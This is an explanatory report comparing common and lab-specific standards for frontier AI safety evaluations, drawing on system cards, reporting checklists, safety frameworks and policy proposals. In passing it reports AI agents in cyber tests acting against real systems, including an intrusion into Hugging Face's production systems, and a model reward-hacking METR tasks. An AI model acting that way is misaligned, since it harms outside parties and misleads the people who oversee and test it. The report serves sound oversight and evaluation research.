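# Common or Lab-Specific Standards for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations

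## What frontier safety evaluations are and which parts could be shared

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The companies that develop these models, known as labs, run safety evaluations, which test each model for abilities and behaviour that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems without being asked. Some evaluations look for dangerous abilities, some look for dangerous behaviour, and some try to defeat the safeguards the lab has put around the model. The lab then publishes results in a model report, which is released with the model and often titled "model card" or "system card".

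Evaluation methods vary with what the tester wants to know. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body, distinguishes benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a standard score), red-teaming (experts attack the model to find its flaws) and controlled trials (one group attempts a task with the model's help and another without it). The Forum adds that current evaluations differ substantially in method, purpose and terminology.

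### One evaluation from start to finish

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated at its highest level for cyberattack ability. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how OpenAI reached that rating.

An evaluation starts from a threat: an account of who could do what harm, and how a model would help. OpenAI worked with three catastrophes: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system with losses in the billions. For each, it asked whether Astra reduces the skill, time or money that an attacker needs. It also considered harm with no attacker at all, where the model itself breaks into systems without permission. Other labs worry about cyberattacks too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*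 (2025), in which an evaluation nonprofit compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies, lists them among the three most common threats, beside biological weapons and the automation of AI research. (A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold.)

Testers can't stage a financial catastrophe to see whether a model would cause one, so they choose tasks that represent parts of one. OpenAI used four public benchmarks, two internal ones, long exercises under its own security experts, and testing by an outside company. ExploitBench, one of the public benchmarks, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives the flawed source code, a short description of the bug, and the change that fixed it. It must then build an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw.

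A language model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software, tools and instructions that surround it during a test and let it run commands, read the results and try again. In the expert-led exercises, OpenAI ran Astra in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, with web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. Whether to allow internet access is itself contested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had allowed it to mirror an attacker's tools, until agents in a small number of runs acted against real systems and people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls under which the institute resumed most of its testing.

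Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's best performance. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the usual techniques: better prompts, extra training on the kind of task being tested, breaking the model's safeguards, and building more software around it. Using more computation also helps. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack, it allowed 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) per attempt, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the tester didn't try hard enough to elicit its best performance, so OpenAI treats its own results as a lower bound on what Astra can do.

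Scoring turns a model's attempts into a number. On ExploitBench, a model can reach 16 milestones on the way to full control of the target. A flaw counts as 1 if the model runs code of its choice in any of five attempts, and otherwise as *k*/16, where *k* is the number of different milestones reached. The benchmark score is the average over the 41 flaws. ExploitGym, another of the public benchmarks, gives no credit for partial progress. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model scored 32% on ExploitBench, but it would have scored zero under an all-or-nothing rule because it never ran code of its choice on a target.

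Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI distrusted the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and got in by using a different known flaw that it recalled. It had probably seen such material in training. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI therefore built an internal version of the test from 20 flaws that had come to light more recently. This version is more informative about Astra, but outsiders cannot run it on other labs' models.

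A score also needs a baseline, the human or earlier-model performance it is compared with. For cyberattacks, OpenAI mostly compared Astra with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra succeeded on ten of 22 internal targets and Sol on one. In biology, OpenAI compares models with people, and the scoring rule can determine whether a model falls above or below the human baseline. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, the expert consensus scored 80%. Astra scored 63%, or 90% if every refusal counts as a correct answer, which is how OpenAI calculates a cautious upper figure.

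A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber ability if it can either find and exploit, without human help, unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Benchmark scores don't directly show whether a model meets these conditions, so OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating system. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but that build turned out to lack some of the usual defences. It needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release, and less than 12 hours to break into the operating system.

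Irregular, the outside company, got a different result on hardened targets. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for Sol. The two testers may define "hardened" differently, or Astra may have done better with web access and dozens of subordinate agents than in Irregular's environment, which had no public internet. Because both the tasks and the harness differed, a reader cannot separate the two explanations.

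In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened its safeguards, and on 1 September concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for launch. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced cyber functions.

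The system card, dated 3 September, is the last layer and the only one most people see. It leaves out the names of the products that Astra broke into, and its account of the safeguards summarises a longer internal report. Even reports from a single lab are not always comparable. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare the new scores on its tests of harmful requests with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and data have changed since.

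### Who runs evaluations, and who reads them

Labs do most of the testing, since they have the model first and know it best. Independent evaluators such as Irregular, METR and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio test some models too, usually by arrangement with the lab. They bring expertise and some independence, but they depend on the lab for access and often for how much time they have to test.

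Governments have set up their own testing bodies. AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Its American counterpart, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, under a plan that NIST (2025) described. Its current name, used on NIST's page, is the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The latest change follows the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The centre's assessments up to the summer of 2026 carry the name CAISI, the name most people in the field know.

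CAISI gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, lists agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI by mid-2026. It also lists 11 jurisdictions with some kind of testing institute. Ten such institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which issues guidance on how to test.

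Government testers can give models from rival labs the same tasks, which no single lab is well placed to do. UK AISI's "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By July four released models had completed it, and Kimi K3 did so in one of ten attempts. AISI has since built harder simulations. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run on a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI has yet to report other labs' results on that network, so its hardest common test can't yet be used to compare labs.

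Different readers want different things from the same report. A regulator needs to know whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards hold. Another lab can learn what its own next model may soon be able to do. An auditor has to check the lab's statements against evidence, a customer may be choosing between two products, and members of the public mostly want to know whether to worry. The regulator and the customer especially need to compare results across labs. The lab's own engineers have to decide which safeguard to strengthen, so a test fitted closely to their model may be more useful to them.

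### How the variety arose

The current variety is partly deliberate. Labs began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, each on its own initiative. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024) records that more companies joined later; METR counts four. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each signatory promised to publish its own framework, with thresholds for the risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, nine of them with capability thresholds. Later rules also let developers set their own thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes the thresholds it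 uses, and signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable. Neither text, in the passages that METR quotes, sets one threshold for all developers.

### What "common" can mean

Any layer of an evaluation can be shared while the others remain specific to one lab. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of simulated attacks, every model got the same tasks, the same attack tools, two hours, and a cap of 150 or 500 steps depending on the task. But OpenAI's model ran in Codex, while Anthropic's model and two models without a harness of their own ran in Claude Code. The scores therefore compare pairs of model and harness, which is reasonable if attackers would use the same pairs but misleading for anyone who wants to compare the models alone. OpenAI also mixed shared and lab-specific layers when it ran the public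 benchmark SEC-bench Pro on Astra but replaced part of the public grading procedure, which it had found inaccurate.

| Layer | Lab-specific form (mostly from the Astra example) | Common form |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The lab's own catastrophe scenarios | Cyberattack as a category in most frameworks |
| Tasks | An internal set of 22 targets | ExploitBench, open to any tester |
| Harness | Codex with up to 64 subordinate agents | One harness for every model |
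| Elicitation | Prompts, tools and extra training of the lab's choice | A fixed allowance, such as 100 million tokens |
| Scoring | The lab's improved grader for SEC-bench Pro | The benchmark's public grader |
| Baseline | The lab's previous model | Human expert performance on the same tasks |
| Threshold | The lab's own "Critical" level | One danger level for all labs (so far a proposal) |
| Decision | Leadership, on the advice of an internal group | The Seoul rule: no release if risk stays intolerable |
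| Report | A system card in the lab's own form | One list of required contents |

People who call for "common evaluations" can mean quite different things. A common test means the same tasks with the same scoring, so that two labs' results are comparable if their harnesses and elicitation are also alike. A common method means the same procedure on tasks that may differ. For instance, each lab might compare its model with the same kind of expert and allow it the same amount of computation. A common reporting format is an agreed list of what an evaluation report must state, and in what form. It could require every lab to name its harness, its token limit and its treatment of refusals without changing any tests. A common threshold is the level of danger at which every lab must act, however each one measures it.

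In practice, some of these layers can be shared without the others. In its early lessons, UK AISI argued that there is "immense and compound value" in approaching evaluation from many angles, and in the same document called for a shared standard for risk and capability thresholds. Labs can use different tasks and still apply the same threshold, but this requires a mapping, a rule for working out what a result or threshold in one format corresponds to in another. Without a mapping, two labs could accept the same threshold but be unable to tell whether their different tests place it at the same point. A standards body such as ISO, which writes technical standards by an agreed consensus procedure, could in principle write a standard for any of these layers.

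### Adequate and shared, or better and incompatible

The choice between common and lab-specific standards is hard only if sharing lowers the quality of evaluations. One test is better than another if it more often flags models that have a dangerous ability and more often clears models that lack it. A test is adequate if it is accurate enough for the decision that depends on it, even if a better test exists. Would safety then gain more from one adequate evaluation and reporting format that every lab uses, or from several better formats whose results nobody can compare?

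Suppose, for illustration, that a shared test would catch 80 of every 100 dangerous models and the labs' separate tests would catch 90. The benefits of comparing results would have to make up for the ten extra models the shared test missed. For example, a regulator might notice that one model is far more dangerous than its rivals, or a second tester might repeat the work and find a mistake. The real rates are unknown, and testers cannot work them out from their results alone, because a low score gives only a lower bound on a model's ability.

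There are three main positions on whether labs should standardize their evaluations. The first is that labs should adopt a common format now, even an imperfect one, because outsiders cannot oversee labs without being able to compare their evaluations. The second is that labs should be free to use different evaluations, because the science is young and a test fixed too early would miss dangers that a variety of tests might catch. The third is that labs should standardize only their reporting, with each lab disclosing the same facts in the same form about whatever evaluations it chooses to run.

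## How far the labs' own evaluations and reports differ

All three positions start from the complaint that outsiders can't compare the labs' evaluations. One possible cause is that labs test for the same thing in different ways. For example, two labs might both test their models on virology, but one asks for a single correct answer and the other for every correct answer. Another is that a lab leaves information out of its reports. Labs have to agree with each other to remove the differences in method, but any lab can fix its own omissions by reporting more. Most published studies count omissions, and the differences show up mainly where someone has compared a few results side by side.

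### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a list of what a model report should state about each test of a model's chemical or biological abilities. The list covers only benchmarks. Scores on it measure the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a lab can get full marks for clearly reporting a bad evaluation. Labs that follow STREAM share a reporting format but still choose their own tasks.

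It began as a checklist by one co-author, Luca Righetti of the research organisation GovAI. Three lead authors extended it separately, drawing on shortcomings they had seen in recent model reports, and then merged their drafts. 23 outside experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented. Five people then used a near-final version to score two real model reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response. The final version has 28 criteria in six groups.

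| Group | Criteria | What the lab must state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability and the threat that the test bears on; which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | Number and type of questions; who wrote the answer key; how human or automated graders worked and how far they agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version; the safeguards active during the test; the prompts, tools and limits |
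| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other testing conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Which people took the test, how they scored, and with what time and tools; if nobody took it, why not and what to compare with instead |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion on risk; what would have overturned it; a forecast; how long staff had to weigh the results before release; any disagreements |

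Most of these are facts that a lab already has, and McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are often enough to report them. The harder criteria require a lab to state which scores would count as strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether it chose those ranges before running the test. In one made-up example, a lab registers in advance that a score under 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would rule out expert skill at fixing laboratory problems. A higher score would prove much less, because multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work, so the lab would have to test further.

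On each criterion, a report scores 0.5 if it meets the minimum requirement, 1 if it also contains all or most of the further details, and 0 otherwise. On uncertainty, for instance, a report needs a confidence interval to score 0.5 and must also give the number of runs to score 1. Scorers grade each test separately on every criterion except interpretation, which they grade once for the whole report. McCaslin and colleagues hold that a report gives outsiders enough information to scrutinise it only if it scores 1 on every criterion, which is a very demanding standard.

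The scores are based only on the model report itself, so a lab gets no credit for a human baseline published in the benchmark's own paper unless it repeats the figure. A lab may keep dangerous details secret without losing marks if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body vouches for them in the report.

### Three labs' reports against the checklist

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti used STREAM, which they had helped write, to score the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports date from spring 2025, before the standard existed. They were chosen because they were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published no report for their flagship model, or too little to score, so the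 results overstate how well the industry as a whole reports. Two analysts scored most of the tests independently, all three settled the disagreements, and each company's safety team had a chance to object.

Of the 23 criteria tallied, 16 were met at least in part by at least one lab, and eight were met in full. No single report came close to that combined record. OpenAI's account of ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols, met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, but its account of another test in the same document met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best account met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19. The reports also had different strengths. OpenAI explained clearly how it had turned ProtocolQA from multiple choice into open questions, Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, and Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals.

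None of the three met the other seven criteria. No report contained a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the lab's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest some innocent reasons for these omissions. A published question might leak into training data or reveal something sensitive, elicitation methods may be commercially valuable or useful to attackers, and a lab that weighs all its evidence together may find it hard to write a rule in advance. But they argue that a lab can black out parts of a question and show its elicitation methods to an outside body that vouches for them.

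The missing details on elicitation are the most serious of these gaps, because a low score is hard to interpret without them. The lack of sample questions from private tests is nearly as serious. Anthropic, for example, reported a result on 33 private questions about biological weapons, and readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or ability to plan.

All three labs also ran a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory work. If any results in the three reports are comparable, these should be. The table lists them with each lab's threshold for biological weapons, as METR quoted it in December 2025.

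| | OpenAI, o3 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Can a reader compare? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Early version | Later version | Early version | OpenAI with Google DeepMind |
| Answer format | Pick one answer | Pick every correct answer | Pick one answer | OpenAI with Google DeepMind |
| Human baseline | Given | Given | Missing | Only after looking up the missing figure |
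| Confidence interval | Missing | Missing | Given | No |
| Harness, attempts and limits in full | Missing | Missing | Missing | No |
| Sample question | Missing | Missing | Missing | No |
| Threshold | Meaningful help for novices, beyond the tools of 2021 | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | Extra expected harm, against a baseline without generative AI | Not without a mapping |

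The answer format alone can change what a reader concludes. In the easier format, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests that OpenAI's new model was no better at virology than the old one. SecureBio later tested both in the harder format, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards. But readers couldn't compare OpenAI's 59% with a score from a lab that used the harder format, however complete the two reports were.

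Google DeepMind's report gave no expert baseline for its six biology and chemistry tests. Its chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so it showed steady progress but not how close the model was to expert level. Reed and colleagues looked up expert scores for the six tests and added them to the chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. The virology comparison is still slightly off, because the experts took that test in a harder format than the model did.

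These reports are a year and a half old, and all three labs have since released much stronger models. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time, and they asked others to repeat the exercise on newer releases. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra is more informative on at least one biology test, for which it gives an expert baseline and explains how refusals were counted. The exact scores from 2025 therefore shouldn't be taken as current. The virology comparison will probably stay relevant longer, because it depended on the answer format each lab chose and not on how much each lab disclosed.

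### Missing settings in the wider record

Public reporting is also thin well outside biology. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that gathers published test results of every kind and marks what is missing from them. Each card combines a description of the benchmark, the record of a particular test run and basic facts about the model. It also traces a score to its exact source. For example, it shows that the score in "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark, within a collection run by the firm Artificial Analysis.

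The card then shows whether a result comes with the settings others would need to rerun the test, how much of the benchmark's 28-field description is filled in, who reported the result, and whether results from different sources or setups disagree. It gives no grades. Reuel and colleagues chose the fields after reviewing 52 papers, then interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff about what they needed.

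They ran the tool over 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Of the unique combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% were missing at least one basic setting. The limit on output length was missing for 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was missing for 93.9%. For agentic benchmarks, where a model acts over many steps with tools, the evaluation plan and limits were always missing. The median benchmark had 10.7% of its description filled in.

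Developers reported fewer of their evaluation settings than third parties did. Across 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both had published results, third parties reported an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and developers reported none.

The tool draws on leaderboards, testing software and community contributions, so it may count a setting as missing when a lab mentions it only in a long PDF. Most of the benchmarks measure general ability rather than danger. Results that only the developer has reported are a smaller problem for safety benchmarks (0.8%) than for agentic benchmarks (15.1%).

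In the study, only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs, so there was usually nothing to check a score against. Where different organisations had reported the same metric, 94 of 181 groups of results differed by more than 5%, the threshold at which the tool flags a difference. Counted over all the pairs with more than one reporter, the share was only 7.2%, so how often scores conflict depends heavily on what one counts. When scores conflict and the test settings are missing, a reader can't tell a difference in method from a mistake. If the reader knew, for example, that one tester had allowed longer answers, they could discount the difference or rerun the test with equal limits.

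Testers also leave out facts about themselves. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how well they explained the context of the testing. Each report got 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine items: the tester's justifications, assumptions and limitations, and six facts such as who did the testing, what access they had and who reviewed the work. The average was 0.86. Reports scored fairly well on what was tested (1.25) and how (1.15), badly on the testers' access and resources (0.35), and worst on integrity (0.15), which covers how the testers were chosen and paid.

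One lab's reports could vary as much as reports from different labs. Four Google DeepMind documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44. Reports from outside the companies had omissions too. Those by METR and UK AISI all scored zero on integrity, so a common format that applied only to labs would address only some of the omissions.

### What the safety frameworks promise

A lab's safety framework sets out which tests the lab has publicly committed to run and what happens after a bad result, so differences between frameworks lead to differences in model reports. The frameworks cover similar topics. METR looked for nine common elements in the twelve companies' frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way to update the policy. Eleven cover protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. Nine set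 conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Nine state when or how often the company will run evaluations.

Only seven of the twelve companies' policies commit them to bringing out a model's full abilities during tests. The other five include the policies of xAI and Magic, which METR singles out for relying heavily on benchmark scores. Neither company promises that its testers will try to get the highest score the model can reach.

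The labs' safety frameworks also cover quite different risks. Google DeepMind's covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend). Meta's covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological risks. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are serious harms but mostly not the catastrophes the other frameworks address.

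Differences in how the labs word their biological weapons thresholds can change whether a model crosses them. OpenAI's "High" level applies when a model gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat. Anthropic's comparable level applies only when a model helps people to make or obtain a weapon and also to deploy it. A model that could help make a weapon but not deploy it might therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Google DeepMind defines the attacker by resources, whereas the other two use skill, and its threshold depends on an estimate of expected harm.

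The labs define even shared terms differently. OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft's example of a "medium-skilled" actor is someone with a science or engineering education, so the same person could be a novice to one company and medium-skilled to the other. The labs have published all these thresholds quite fully, and further disclosure wouldn't remove the differences between them.

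*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated that a company adopting the best practice of any of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the weakness therefore comes from companies not copying what a competitor already does. No company has earned the other 46 points, so a common standard assembled from the best existing frameworks would not close that part of the gap. STREAM's results were similar, with 16 criteria met by at least one lab and seven met by none.

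| Part of the framework | Best of all companies combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment of risk (safeguards) | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risk | 39% | 17% |

Companies could gain most from copying one another on governance, where older industries offer models to follow, and least on risk analysis, the part closest to evaluations. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, because the thresholds often use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most scored near zero on plans to look for dangers not yet identified. Several companies also judge risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking their own policies.

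The percentages depend on strict criteria. Siméon Campos, a co-author, had helped write the framework behind the criteria, and companies in a young field may reasonably fall short of practices that aviation took decades to develop. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The ranking and the 46-point gap are still informative because they compare the companies on one scale and depend less on how strict the criteria should be.

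### What outsiders could conclude from one lab's report

A long, detailed and carefully argued report can still leave an expert reader unsure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, makes its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims. One is that models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities from testers. Another is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without Anthropic having noticed. Some claims have supporting claims of their own. The misalignment section also lists its limitations and includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the argument.

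Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, examined that section in October, using only Anthropic's internal version of the document. They described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages but did neither, and its comments did not change the researchers' conclusions.

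Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' abilities, and little to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. That is a serious weakness, because limits on ability provide less assurance with each new model.

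The reviewers saw some examples that Anthropic left out of the published report. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A common format would have prevented this omission only if it required the lab to disclose the examples or have an outsider vouch for them.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that people are discussing how to audit the labs' claims before the labs have made claims fit to audit. She says companies don't make structured, standardised statements about risk that an outsider could show to be true or false. They do publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to know whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Anthropic's numbered claims are a partial exception. A critic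 can dispute them one by one, though phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" leave it unclear what evidence would prove them wrong.

METR's reviews of a different danger, the automation of research and development, show how much such reviews depend on access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which rated the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as very low. METR judged that the report didn't adequately support this rating, although Anthropic had also shared some unpublished material.

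External testing didn't settle the matter either. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, so the tasks were too few and too easy to show the limits of its abilities. METR concluded, partly from earlier trends and a little extra information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

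By the August edition, Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated AI research, so even a reader who followed only this lab could no longer directly compare the two editions' verdicts. METR had far better access for that edition, including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, so it and Anthropic still disagreed about the threshold after most of the omissions had been repaired.

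## The case for one common format now

METR could challenge Anthropic's verdict because it had special access, but most readers have only the published report. Advocates of a common format want those readers to have every lab's results in one form soon, even if the form is imperfect. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued on the company's behalf for moving quickly in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He conceded that no first step would be perfect, but wrote that "the greater risk now is waiting too long to take one". The essay was about legislation as well as standards, and common testing was among the things OpenAI wanted. Lehane responded to the worry that an early standard would lock in early mistakes by saying that harmonised requirements can still change.

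### Why comparable results would help

When two scores differ, readers need to know whether the models differ or only the tests. METR's time-horizon measure is designed to settle this. It estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a given reliability. METR gives each batch of models the same tasks and scoring and a small set of shared harnesses, and it retested models when it expanded the tasks and moved to new software. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) cites this as a good use of a fixed setup, because readers can attribute a difference in scores to the models. Lab-specific formats rarely allow that, as the virology results from 2025 showed. But METR has the advantage of running all the tests itself, whereas a common format would have to make many testers' results comparable.

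A common format would also stop a lab from presenting its results in whatever way makes it look best. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model had earned some of its successes by reward hacking, or exploiting a shortcut in the task or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours. A lab free to decide whether to count them could quote the high figure to customers and the low one to a regulator. There is no evidence that any lab has done so, but Google DeepMind's chart without expert scores showed that the freedom to choose a format already affects what readers learn.

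A common format would let several readers reuse the same evidence. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI safety effort at NIST in 2023, sees federal purchasing as the quickest way to make this happen. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) proposes that agencies require suppliers to provide results from a public set of tests, along with the method and the uncertainty. A supplier could then show every agency the same results. NIST has validated cryptographic products under a common standard since 1995, and Taylor credits that programme with creating a market for trustworthy ones. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI describes a similar aim for the Appia Foundation, a standards effort it supports that seeks to make safety practices work across organisations, jurisdictions and supply chains.

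With a common format, small regulators and evaluators would have to learn only one form. A new institute with a handful of staff can't easily master a dozen companies' definitions of "novice" before it reads their results. None of these advocates has measured how much time a common form would save. Even the larger bodies are short of capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined OpenAI's plan for mandatory pre-release testing in the United States and warned that CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release before the requirement could be effective.

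The last argument is about competition, because a lab that delays a model to improve its safeguards falls behind rivals that don't. It will accept the delay more readily if it knows its rivals face the same requirement, which it can know only if all labs measure danger in a comparable way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of this argument in a July op-ed. He proposed a US-led international forum to guard against "the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. At the end of November OpenAI went further, proposing shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with a safety check at each limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company described its own recent pause in training as a competitive disadvantage.

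For this argument to hold, labs would need not only a common reporting format but also a common threshold and some assurance that their rivals were respecting it. Comparable results could even weaken precautions at companies that judge risk relative to competitors, because those companies could see exactly how far a rival had relaxed its standards.

### OpenAI's proposal and the UN meeting

OpenAI published its most detailed call for international standards, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September 2026. Its two main proposals are a mechanism to connect national and international standards, and common measurements with rules for reporting incidents.

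The mechanism would build on the AI safety institutes that ten countries have set up, including the UK, Japan, India and Kenya. CAISI and national industry bodies would handle standard-setting, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*. Each government would decide whether and how to write the standards into law. OpenAI stressed that the standards would not be "licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". It compared them to the rules of aviation and finance, where countries share technical standards but keep their own authority.

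The measurements could cover three areas. The first is progress towards recursive self-improvement, OpenAI's term for AI that takes on more of the work of developing its own successors. This would include how much of a company's research already runs autonomously. The second is human oversight, such as which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by a person. The third is incidents, which companies would track, report and classify on a common severity scale. An OpenAI official said the incident standards should cover events during testing as well as those after release (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*).

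In July, a system running OpenAI's models in a cyber evaluation found a security flaw and used it to break into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face spotted and stopped the break-in, but according to Taylor, OpenAI took another five days to trace it to one of its own tests. A shared reporting channel might have shortened that delay. Lehane wants the law to require prompt written notice to the affected party in such cases.

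The proposal is a narrower plan for evaluations than its title suggests. Its three areas don't include biological tests, human baselines or the scoring of cyberattacks, which account for much of the variety in current model reports. Altman asked for more at a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council on 23 September, where he called for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, as Xinhua reported in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also wanted rapid incident reports and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and experts to warn each other of new vulnerabilities.

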